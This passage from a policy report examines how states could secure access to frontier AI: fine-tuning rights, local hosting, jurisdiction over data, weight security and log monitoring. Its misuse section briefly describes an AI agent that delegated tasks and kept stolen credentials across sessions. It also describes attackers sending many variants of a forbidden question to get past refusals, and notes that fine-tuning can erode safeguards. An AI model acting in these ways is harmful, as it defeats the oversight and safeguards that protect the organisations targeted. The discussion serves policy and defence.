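A promise of "fine-tuning rights" that doesn't specify a model could be worth very little. Gemini 3.8 Flash is only about as capable as Kimi K3, which a state could download and tune on its own chips. The recipient could end up choosing between a new model it can't tune and an older one no better than a free alternative. It should ask for tuning to be available by a deadline, such as 90 days after each model's release, or give up the right in exchange for a lower price.

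### National versions so far

Governments that want deeper changes have to negotiate them with the provider. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models exclusively for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified information, which shows that a provider will relax some refusals for a government, at least its own. They are also better at languages and dialects that matter to those agencies. Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

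OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, with the local curriculum and teaching methods built in. On the same day, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version for the UAE government. OpenAI planned to use post-training, which is further training of a finished model, because retraining from scratch would be too expensive. The chatbot would probably be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A single anonymous source who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still settling the details.

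OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will and won't let governments change in its models. In every deployment, OpenAI won't allow its models to enable persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, and it rules out manipulation and anything that erodes participation in civic processes.

OpenAI makes further promises for the products it offers directly to consumers. Localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". People must still be able to get safety-critical information. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why.

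It is unclear which services these further promises cover. The UAE version is for the government's own use, and a ministry could build a public chatbot through the API. Neither is clearly a product OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a recipient's citizens might never see the notices. An access guarantee should apply the rules on facts and notices to any service the public uses, whoever runs it.

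### Whose rules should apply?

Recipients have a reasonable claim to apply their own laws to the model. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, and a company in San Francisco has no obvious authority to decide whether its chatbot should respect that ban. Shevlane distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI. One is letting many people use it, and the other is giving them a collective say in how it is designed and deployed. A state that receives access without any right to adapt the model gets only the first.

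Critics fear censorship and surveillance. A government that controls a chatbot could do more than hide information, as it does when it blocks a website. It could also use the chatbot to argue for the official view in millions of private conversations and to record who asked what. Shevlane notes that developers can deny access to governments that want to use AI for political repression. Developers can do this only while the model stays on their own servers.

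A treaty shouldn't let the provider decide what a recipient may change in the model, although universal limits set by the provider are the usual answer. The provider may be seeking money from the government making the request. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI was trying to raise a further $50 billion when Albergotti reported the talks. OpenAI may well apply its rules fairly anyway.

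Universal limits also can't stop every kind of censorship. A state can place its own filter between the provider and the public and delete any reply that mentions an opposition leader. The limits are more effective against propaganda and surveillance, because the government needs a model that complies with those requests. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because users can get around restrictions or switch to open-weight models on their own devices.

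### Testing a clause

A treaty could sort changes into permitted, negotiable and excluded:

- **Permitted:** The recipient may set the language, tone, terminology, connected data and range of topics of any service it runs.
- **Negotiable:** The recipient may request fine-tuning, omissions required by a published law, and fewer refusals for vetted professionals. The provider must answer within 30 days, and an independent panel settles disputes.
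- **Excluded:** The recipient may not weaken safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, track people for their opinions, or present political persuasion or known falsehoods as neutral information.

Estonia's curriculum is clearly permitted, and a ban on Holocaust denial would probably get through negotiation. The reported Emirati request is harder to classify. Drafting speeches in the government's voice is ordinary work for a press office, but a public chatbot that presents the government's position as neutral information falls under the exclusion. One tuned model could do both jobs, so each service needs separate approval under the clause.

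Suppose a government bans discussion of the opposition's programme a month before an election and asks for the model to follow the ban. The clause as drafted would leave this request open to negotiation, because the law is published and a model that stays silent is neither persuading anyone nor saying anything false. The excluded list therefore needs to cover interference with elections and override the negotiable list.

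Albergotti gives an example that no treaty wording will settle. If a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. The clause would probably allow this. If the treaty adopted OpenAI's rule on safety-critical information, the government would still have to let the chatbot answer a question about HIV treatment. Many people would rightly regard the result as censorship, even though the user is told about it. But open omissions are easier to challenge than hidden ones, and few states would sign a treaty that excluded every law the provider's home country dislikes.

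### Why fine-tuning worries the provider

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Shevlane warned in 2022 that anyone free to retrain a model could teach it abilities its developer had deliberately avoided. An honest ministry could also weaken the safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless training data could make models somewhat less safe. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on a narrow set of flawed programming examples also led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

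Shevlane's solution is to let customers modify the model only through the provider, which vets each proposed change, makes it on its own servers and keeps the weights. The provider can also test the tuned version before anyone uses it, and keep running filters that the tuning doesn't change. This gives the provider a good deal of protection, but it has to repeat the tests for every version. If 30 ministries each had their own version and the underlying model changed four times a year, the provider would have to run 120 rounds of tests a year. The recipient could make its request easier to accept by limiting itself to two or three national versions.

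For cyber defence, a version built by the provider may be better than fine-tuning by the recipient. Google sells a cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon only to approved customers, for defensive work. A recipient with a right to such versions would get fewer refusals without anyone outside Google changing the weights.

### Where adapting ends and developing begins

Distillation, which means training one model on another's replies, is a normal commercial technique. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends it for passing complex reasoning from a larger model to a smaller one. A hospital could use it to make a small model that runs on its own computers, but a state could also use it to begin a frontier programme in breach of its agreement.

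A limit on training compute would not necessarily prevent that. In 2025 DeepSeek improved several smaller open-weight models with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, the set would contain 8 billion tokens. The hypothetical state receives about 11 billion tokens of output a day, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's price the examples would cost $320,000. The standard estimate of the computing required is:

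**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For a student model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), the result is about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, and far below Forethought's limit. The treaty could also count the computing that went into the original model, but then a clinic that slightly tuned a large open-weight model might break the limit too.

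Google Cloud notes that distillation brings smaller gains on tasks where the student model already performs close to the teacher. A state would struggle to overtake the guaranteed model through distillation, but it could catch up, which would still defeat much of the purpose of the agreement.

Commercial terms are vague on this point. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to develop models that compete with its services or to extract the weights. A ministry that trains a small model to sort tax letters might be competing with Gemini if a court reads "compete" broadly. A software firm can manage such a dispute, but it is much more dangerous for a state that could lose its whole guarantee of access over a breach.

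Amazon's Nova Forge is close to the line between adapting a model and developing one. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) advertises a service "to build your own frontier models". Customers start from a partly trained version of Amazon's Nova model, mix their own data with Amazon's, and can set their own safety guardrails. Mixing the data reduces what AWS calls catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses basic abilities while learning new material. The service costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). That is about a fifth of what the hypothetical state spends on AI in a day, though heavy training presumably costs extra.

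Nova Forge's name suggests developing a model, which a recipient state would have promised not to do. But customers host the finished model on AWS, and if the weights have to stay there, a state that broke the agreement would lose the model, though it would keep its data and some experienced engineers. This would come fairly close to satisfying O'Keefe's condition that benefits be robust to defection, while giving the recipient real influence over the model.

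The treaty could define adaptation as training that starts from the guaranteed model, runs on the provider's servers and leaves the weights there. Training any other model on the guaranteed model's outputs would count as development if that model scored higher than the best open-weight model on an agreed test. A model that scored no higher would give the state little general ability that it couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model, so a hospital could keep a small model trained this way. However, testers can only examine models they know about. A state that secretly trained a model on those outputs would be breaking the treaty, but inspectors might not find out for some time.

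### Who owns a tuned model?

Customers usually get exclusive use of a tuned model without owning it. Under Google's cloud terms, as reproduced in the Japanese guide *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google holds all intellectual property rights in both the original model and the tuned version. Google promises not to use the customer's version or let anyone else use it, even after the contract ends. If a service allows the customer to export a tuned model, Google licenses it as software. Under Google Cloud's (2025) general software terms, such a licence is non-transferable, and the customer must delete all copies when the agreement ends.

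Owning the tuned model would not help the state much if it changed provider, because the tuning adjusts one particular set of weights. Google's adjustments would not work on an OpenAI model. The state can take its training examples, test questions, instructions and connected data to the new provider. These will also outlast the tuned model, which OpenAI shuts down along with the underlying model.

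The guarantee should therefore give the recipient ownership of all this material, including any examples the provider's staff wrote for the national version, in a format that a rival provider can read. The provider should need the recipient's permission to train its other models on the material. A large collection of corrected court summaries or dialect conversations could improve the provider's product everywhere, so the recipient could reasonably ask for a discount in return for permission.

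## Where would the model run, and whose law would apply?

A model adapted to a country's laws and dialects can still run in a data centre on another continent. Many governments would like it closer, and providers increasingly offer data residency, a commitment to store or process data inside a named territory. This commitment does not determine who has legal control over the machines. If a company is subject to a country's jurisdiction and able to comply, that country's courts can order it to produce a file, and its government can order it to stop a service, wherever the machines are.

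### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in March 2018, when the Supreme Court was about to rule in a dispute with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the law made a ruling unnecessary. Under the United States Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), a provider must disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

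*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) explains that the law applies to data a company controls, wherever the data is stored. An American company that keeps a ministry's files in Marseille and can retrieve them from Seattle controls them. If it has only sold software to an independent French operator and can't log in, it probably doesn't control the files. The law very probably covers an AI company that stores a ministry's conversations.

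The Act does not allow bulk collection. Investigators can get the content of a customer's files only if a judge finds probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* argues that the Act only clarified a long-established principle. The European Union adopted a similar rule for its own investigators in 2023. Intelligence agencies use a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and companies can disclose very little about the orders they receive under it.

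If American law conflicts with the recipient's law, a provider can ask a US court for relief. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that courts can excuse a violation that another country's law compels, and that the CLOUD Act has a special rule for certain countries with a US data-sharing agreement. A recipient state could ask for such an agreement as part of its access guarantee. But these agreements are reciprocal, so the state would have to lift its own legal barriers to qualifying American orders.

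On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's explicit consent. He could not, PPC Land reported. The question concerned data from schools, town halls and other public bodies, according to Heise's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA summed up Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux added that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that no European company had been affected.

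Microsoft, Google and Amazon's AWS, which together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, testified under oath on 13 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that a rapporteur repeatedly asked whether they would have to hand over French data once their appeals had failed. Google's representative said the company obeys the courts wherever it operates. Microsoft and AWS avoided answering yes or no. Microsoft said it had never disclosed a European public body's data, and mentioned one case in three years involving a private company. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

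So disclosure appears to be rare, at least under the orders that companies can talk about. A state signing a ten-year guarantee still has to consider how its relations with Washington might change. It can reduce the risk by encrypting stored files with a key that only it holds. But this doesn't fully protect prompts, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it.

### Five arrangements compared

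The table assumes an American provider. "Local" means in the recipient state.

| Arrangement | Delay | Cost | Who holds the weights | Who can switch it off | Whose courts can demand data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data centres abroad | None | Ordinary price | Provider | Provider, US government, country hosting the chips | American courts and those of the host country |
| Local storage only | Short if the provider has a local site | Small | Provider, abroad | Provider, US government, country hosting the chips | American and local courts, and possibly those where the chips are |
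| Local inference run by the provider | Short at an existing site; often two to three and a half years for a large new one | A surcharge at an existing site; much more for a new one | Provider, on local machines | Provider, US government, recipient state | American and local courts |
| Licensed local company | Probably years | Licence fee, local engineers, guards | Local company | Local company, recipient state; the provider can stop updates | Local courts, and American ones if the provider can still reach the data |
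| Isolated government installation | Months to years | Licence fee, guards, enough chips for the peak | Government, perhaps in encrypted form | Government, and the provider if the software needs renewing | In practice, only local courts |

Moving the disks or chips to the recipient state changes little about who can stop the service, because the provider still runs it. The state gains real control only when an organisation other than the provider operates the model.

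Local inference has practical advantages, though. It satisfies laws that require health or tax records to stay in the country, and it keeps working if an undersea cable breaks. It also gives the recipient's government physical access to the machines. That access deters the provider from leaving in a commercial dispute, but it may worry the provider's security staff.

The long delays apply mainly to large new sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 34 months from approval to operation in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea. The hypothetical state of 10 million people would need only 2,340 chips to meet its peak demand. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses a little over 200 megawatts for about 100,000 chips. At that rate, the state's chips would need about 5 megawatts, which could fit into an existing commercial data centre. At the time of the French hearing, AWS and Google owned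 no data centres in France and rented space in other companies' buildings.

Delaying the whole service until local hosting is ready would be expensive, even if the wait were short. If the model is worth $12 per million tokens to the state and costs $5, the state loses about $256 million in net benefit for each year without it. The guarantee should start with remote service and set a deadline for moving the work that has to run locally.

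### What providers sell today

OpenAI began letting business customers store data in Europe in February 2025, and had extended the option to about ten countries and regions by that November. This covered saved conversations and files, but OpenAI could still process requests elsewhere. It now also processes requests in a region the customer chooses, for 10% more. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, is meant to keep customer data and processing within the EU and its close trading partners. Both companies remain under American jurisdiction.

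The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, goes further. Its first data centres are in Germany, and European staff run it separately from the rest of AWS. They have a copy of the source code, and AWS says they could keep the service going if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS also commits by contract to give customers 12 months' notice before ending any service.

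AWS still owns this cloud, and a notice period in its contracts does not bind the US government. When asked what it would do if Washington ordered a shutdown, AWS promised to do everything it could to continue the service, and cited a Dutch justice ministry study's assessment that such an interruption was improbable. The inquiry's chair asked for written details to rule out "sovereign-washing".

The sovereign cloud's source code doesn't include other companies' AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude. A state that wants to use Claude there should ask whether the weights are stored on that cloud and whether European staff may keep running them if Anthropic withdraws permission. In June 2026, AWS revoked access to Anthropic's suspended models everywhere.

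OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees, runs on Delos Cloud, which belongs to the German software company SAP and uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP and OpenAI planned to launch it in 2026 (SAP, 2025). As the operator, Delos can answer to German law, but it relies on two American companies for its cloud software and its models. OpenAI also wants its own data centres in Germany and was still trying to arrange them in August 2026, according to Ernicke in *Deutschland-Ausbau*.

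Google and Microsoft sell systems that can run with no outside connection. Google told the French inquiry that its system includes AI, is popular with defence and financial customers, and can't be disconnected because it has no outside connection. Google has offered Gemini models for these systems since 2025. With Microsoft's Azure Local, customers own the hardware and can run it in their own data centres. OpenAI has put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, though a foreign government might not be able to get the same arrangement.

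An isolated system runs whatever model was last installed on it, so the contract should set a deadline for delivering each new one. The system also needs skilled staff. Google promises that customers of its ordinary cloud can access its code if it interrupts the service, but its representative admitted that using the code would not be simple. Another witness told the Assemblée nationale that a data centre without documentation and people able to run it is an empty shell.

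### A licensed company in each country

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint frontier project led by the United States and describes two ways to share its model. Users in every participating country could send requests to a central API. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there.

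Belfield prefers neither central access nor local copies outright. Central access reduces the risk of theft and misuse, while local copies may respond faster and suit governments that want to hold the weights. He compares transferring the weights to a central enrichment plant shipping fuel to power stations, with an international agency checking that nobody copies the model or trains it to do something dangerous. But the participants in his proposal are close American allies that help pay for the project. A state that has only agreed not to compete would probably find it harder to get the weights.

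France already has licensed operators for cloud software. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs Google's technology under French law. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer on the board, with no vote or veto. When Google releases an update, the update goes into quarantine, and Thales decides whether to install it. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French security certification for sensitive data, which excludes American-owned providers. Bleu, a similar company owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology and was still waiting for the certification in May 2026.

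S3NS took five years to get that far. Now that the company exists, adding a model should be quicker. Google planned to add its AI services by the end of 2026. But every new model would need its own checks, and a three-month review would use up most or all of the guaranteed model's current lead over free models.

Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if Google's updates stop. The rapporteur said France's cybersecurity agency expects attackers to exploit an unpatched flaw within five days on average, while other experts had told her 24 hours. Microsoft's technology director replied that other defences can block an attack, and that the risk would not become serious for at least several months. A recipient should plan for the shorter estimates, particularly now that AI models can turn published security fixes into working attacks.

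### Data embassies

Hosting abroad is sometimes safer than hosting locally. In the hours after Russia invaded in February 2022, AWS helped Ukraine secure more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 government bodies, so that they no longer depended on data centres Russia could bomb. A state can prepare for such an attack by setting up a data embassy, which is a site in another country that the host has agreed to treat somewhat like an embassy.

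Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of its essential registers in a data centre there. Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize Estonia's equipment, or enter its part of the site without permission. The two governments needed their own treaty because a room of servers is not clearly a diplomatic mission under existing law.

Gulf states have proposed broader versions. A 2018 Bahraini law lets data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres stay under their own national law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres in the kingdom under their own rules. These sites could offer plenty of power and chips, but they could also become targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after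 the conflict with Iran began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

A data embassy's immunity binds only the host country. Luxembourg's promise would not stop an American court from ordering an American company to produce data the company could reach, or stop the US government from ordering that company to end a service.

For AI access, a data embassy inside the provider's own country may be more useful. The recipient would own servers in the United States, and a treaty and statute would exempt the recipient's data from American warrants. Because the weights would never leave the country, the provider would take little extra security risk. The US government could still cut off the service, so this arrangement suits a state that worries more about confidentiality than about losing access.

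### What it costs to guard the weights

Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies have probably improved since then. Stopping a determined state requires level four or five, which would mean that staff at the site go through intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms.

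Each additional copy gives thieves another target. If every site has the same chance of a theft in a given year, and the sites are independent:

**chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − chance per site)<sup>number of sites</sup>**

If 30 recipient states each hosted one copy of the model, and each site had a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 26%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the provider's own foreign data centres carry some risk too. But a provider that trusts its own security could reasonably object to relying on the security of 30 other governments.

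The cost of guarding a site is mostly fixed, so small states would do better to share one. If guarding a site takes 60 people at $150,000 each, it costs $9 million a year. That is about 5% of the example state's $183 million AI bill, but about half the bill of a state with one million people and the same use per person.

An isolated installation also can't rent its idle chips to outsiders at night. At $11 per chip per hour, 2,340 chips cost about $620,000 a day, compared with $500,000 for the remote service. With the guards, the state would pay at least $52 million a year more, before any licence fee for the model. If a day without the model costs the state $1.2 million, isolation pays for itself only if it prevents more than six weeks of outage a year, and few states should expect that much. A small isolated system for defence, emergency services and the most sensitive files would be easier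 to justify.

Encryption can reduce the risk of theft. Microsoft told the French inquiry about a system that releases a customer's encryption key only after checking that the machine is running the expected software. A provider could protect its weights in the same way, so that the local operator could use the model but not read or copy the weights. However, researchers have defeated such protections when they could physically handle the hardware.

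The provider would want the key to expire regularly, so that it could stop a recipient that broke the agreement. But the provider's government could then order it not to renew the key, which would shut down the system even though it was isolated. The risk depends on how long each key lasts. With a 90-day key, an 18-day suspension starting on a random day would include an expiry date one time in five. If the state always renewed 30 days early, the suspension would end before the key expired. The provider would then have to wait at least a month to shut down a recipient that cheated, though it could probably accept this for an older model.

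### Would local hosting have kept the service running?

Even if the provider had hosted the model locally, foreign users would still have lost access during the 18-day suspension in June 2026, because the American order applied to them wherever they were. Local storage would only have preserved old conversations. American sanctions have had a similar effect on individuals in Europe. Google's representative confirmed to the French inquiry that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom Washington has sanctioned, could not open a Gmail account.

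A licensed company or an isolated government installation could probably have kept running the model for those 18 days. The order was addressed to Anthropic, which would have had no way to shut it off unless a key expired. The Commerce Department could have tried to extend the order to weights already abroad, and a local company with American customers might have obeyed. A government running its own installation would have been harder to pressure.

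However, these local systems would almost certainly have been running one of Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect. A state that had spent years setting up a licensed operator would therefore have kept access to roughly the same models as ordinary customers.

Local operation becomes valuable if an order covers all of a provider's models or lasts for months. Even then, the provider's weights would lose their advantage as open-weight models caught up. The chips and staff would stay useful for longer because they could switch to those models.

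Owning chips doesn't make a state fully independent either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington can't easily stop chips that are already running, but it can block replacements. Brookings suggests buying reserves of chips jointly with other countries.

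A recipient state that pays for local chips should make sure it can load any model onto them without the provider's approval. If the hardware accepts only the provider's software, the state would have nothing to run on its chips during a long cut-off.

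## Who could read a government's prompts and logs?

Whoever runs an AI model can usually read what people send it. A state can prevent this by running the model on its own isolated installation, but because of the cost, most recipient states will send most of their work to the provider's machines.

A prompt often reveals more than the question in it. An official preparing for trade talks might attach two draft offers and ask which concessions the other side would value most. The text shows what the government is prepared to give up, and the attachments may name companies and officials. If the official uses an agent, the record also includes the files it opened, the commands it ran and perhaps the passwords it used. Even someone who sees no text can learn from the timing and volume of requests. If a finance ministry's use triples on a Sunday night, it is probably working on something urgent,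 and that information would be valuable to currency traders.

The other side in those talks may be the provider's home government. The hypothetical state of 10 million people uses 100 billion tokens a day, so a 30-day log would hold about 3 trillion tokens, as much text as more than 25 million books. An AI model could search a log that size, even though it would be too long for people to read in full.

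### Following one request

The table follows a request through OpenAI's API on its ordinary terms.

| Step | Who could read it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's software combines the question with instructions and documents | The ministry's IT staff and contractors | The ministry's own logs |
| The encrypted request crosses the internet | Network operators see addresses, times and sizes, but no text | Traffic records |
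| The provider's network decrypts it | OpenAI and, for its US and EU addresses, its contractor Cloudflare | Account, usage and billing data |
| Safety software checks it | Automated classifiers, and sometimes human reviewers | Prompts and replies, for up to 30 days |
| The model processes it | Software on the provider's machines | An encrypted cache, for up to 24 hours |
| An agent contacts outside services | Each service it contacts | Whatever that service's rules allow |
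| The reply returns | OpenAI and the ministry | With some features, the conversation, for 30 days or until the customer deletes it |

Customers can give the model a template for its replies. OpenAI treats the template as "system data", which it may store outside the region the customer has chosen. Even a blank template could be worth stealing, because a field called "maximum tariff cut" would suggest that a government was considering tariff cuts.

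### What the providers keep

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API customers' data unless the customers opted in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes a similar promise to businesses, and so does Google Cloud. But OpenAI may train on conversations in consumer accounts, including ChatGPT Plus, the product Malta gives its citizens, unless the user opts out.

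A provider that doesn't train on a customer's data may still store it. Business customers can apply for the provider's approval to use zero data retention, under which it discards prompts and replies after processing them, but many features don't qualify. OpenAI's exceptions include uploaded files, fine-tuning and batch jobs. Anthropic excludes batch jobs, files and the sessions of agents it hosts. A ministry that summarised its archive in batch jobs to save money would therefore lose zero retention for that work.

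The most capable models have had stricter rules. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required data from Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example when software flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. AWS's *Data retention* told customers in June that they had to agree to share data with the model's provider, though Anthropic now says that data retained through Amazon's Bedrock service stays with AWS.

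Banks and other regulated firms objected. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rule with a new OpenAI system that would preserve zero retention. Anthropic announced its own version two weeks later. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because the requirement still applies to many customers. In early December, Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still listed 30-day retention as required for these models unless Anthropic had expressly authorised an exception.

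OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. In the milder case, it keeps encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it. In the more serious case, staff may read whatever OpenAI's classifiers flag, if the company considers that reasonably necessary to deal with a severe risk. Leicht's objection to standard API terms, that customers usually can't enforce them, also applies to privileged data. An access guarantee should therefore promise zero retention for each new model and let the provider withdraw it only on grounds listed in the treaty.

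### When a court overrides the promise

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, which the New York Times and other publishers wanted as evidence in their copyright suits against the company. OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them, even when the users had nothing to do with the case. A district judge rejected its objection in June.

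OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, along with new logs from accounts the publishers had identified. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

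The order covered ChatGPT Plus and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. If a state had given its citizens Plus, OpenAI would have had to keep their deleted chats because of an American newspaper's lawsuit. OpenAI would have had nothing to keep from a ministry with zero retention. So zero retention protects a customer much better than a promise to delete data later.

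Governments also demand data about particular users. OpenAI reported 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but companies can say very little about intelligence orders, and the CLOUD Act also applies to data they control abroad. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Investigators looking into a child abuse site had learned of two of the suspect's prompts while chatting with the suspect undercover.

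Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows storage "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". The misuse exception is broad, so a recipient state should ask for a definition.

### Misuse, cheating and secrecy

Providers have a good reason to keep logs, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring can also protect the recipient, for example by revealing that a criminal is using an official's stolen password, even when each request looks harmless by itself.

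The parties to an access agreement may also want evidence that the recipient isn't using the model to build its own. Distillation would leave traces in the logs, but volume alone wouldn't reveal it, because a set of examples as large as the one DeepSeek used would be about 0.2% of the example state's output over a year. Someone would have to examine the content to notice, and even then could mistake ordinary use for distillation, since a university might also send a set of difficult mathematics questions.

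Prompts are therefore weak evidence of cheating. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's deliberations, so the agreement should rely mainly on chip counts and use prompts only to follow up a specific suspicion.

Secrecy is worth a good deal to the recipient. Anthropic says many of the companies it consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. If the example state had to keep a fifth of its work off such models, and each million tokens is worth $12 to it and costs $5, it would lose $140,000 a day, or about $51 million a year.

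### Screening without human readers

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer similar compromises. In the zero-retention version, the customer's prompts and the model's replies go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Software searches them for suspicious patterns, and nobody at the AI company reads them. When the software raises an alert, OpenAI sees its category and severity, while the customer gets the full version, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

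Sending alerts only to the customer works well for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but a government customer that was secretly training a model could ignore them. An access agreement would need something closer to OpenAI's system, with alerts about model development also going to a body that both sides trust.

Software still scans every word under either system, and the customer can't easily check what it is scanning for. A provider under a secret order could in principle add a search for a minister's name. A severe cyber alert from a defence ministry can also reveal to OpenAI something about the ministry's work. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps any image flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review. A government that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service is still exposed, because the cloud company then runs the screening.

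The customer pays for storage. At four bytes per token and $0.023 per gigabyte a month, 30 days of the example state's logs would cost less than $300 a month to store, before images and transfer fees. Investigating the alerts would cost far more. If the state's 2 million users each send 20 requests a day and the software flags one request in 100,000, the state gets 400 alerts a day. At half an hour per alert, it would need about 35 analysts to cover a seven-day week. At $150,000 each, they would cost $5.3 million a year, about 3% of the state's AI bill.

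Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that when a provider retains no data, the customer has to investigate instead. A small state may not have 35 suitable analysts, but it could share a team with neighbours it trusts with its alerts.

### Who may open the logs?

If the recipient holds the logs, the agreement has to stop it from editing them. The provider could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each request and reply as it processes them, and keep only the fingerprints. An investigator could later use these to check that the recipient's copy was complete and unaltered. The agreement would also need to specify who may open which logs and why. A reasonable rule would require evidence from outside the logs, such as an undeclared chip cluster, and would let investigators open only the logs for accounts and dates connected with that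 evidence.

A recipient could still destroy the logs or refuse to open them. The agreement could treat either as a breach, but an innocent government might well refuse if the requested logs covered a cabinet crisis. The recipient would also have to keep the logs for longer than 30 days, since investigators may take months to find the other evidence. Storing a full year's text would cost the example state only about $3,400 a month, but the archive would be an excellent target for spies.

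A neutral auditor could read the disputed logs and report only whether the recipient had broken its promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the nearest precedent, a pilot in which the company began admitting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in November 2026 to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, conflicts of interest and disputes over findings. A treaty auditor, however, would have to examine a government rather than an AI company.

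Auditors could also leak a government's prompts and logs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is finished among the risks of letting outsiders test models. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. The same rules would suit auditors of logs, who should also work on the recipient's premises and take no copies. Ten auditors at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 30 recipients. That is cheap, but it would be harder to find ten people whom both Washington and the recipient trust.

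### Confidential computing

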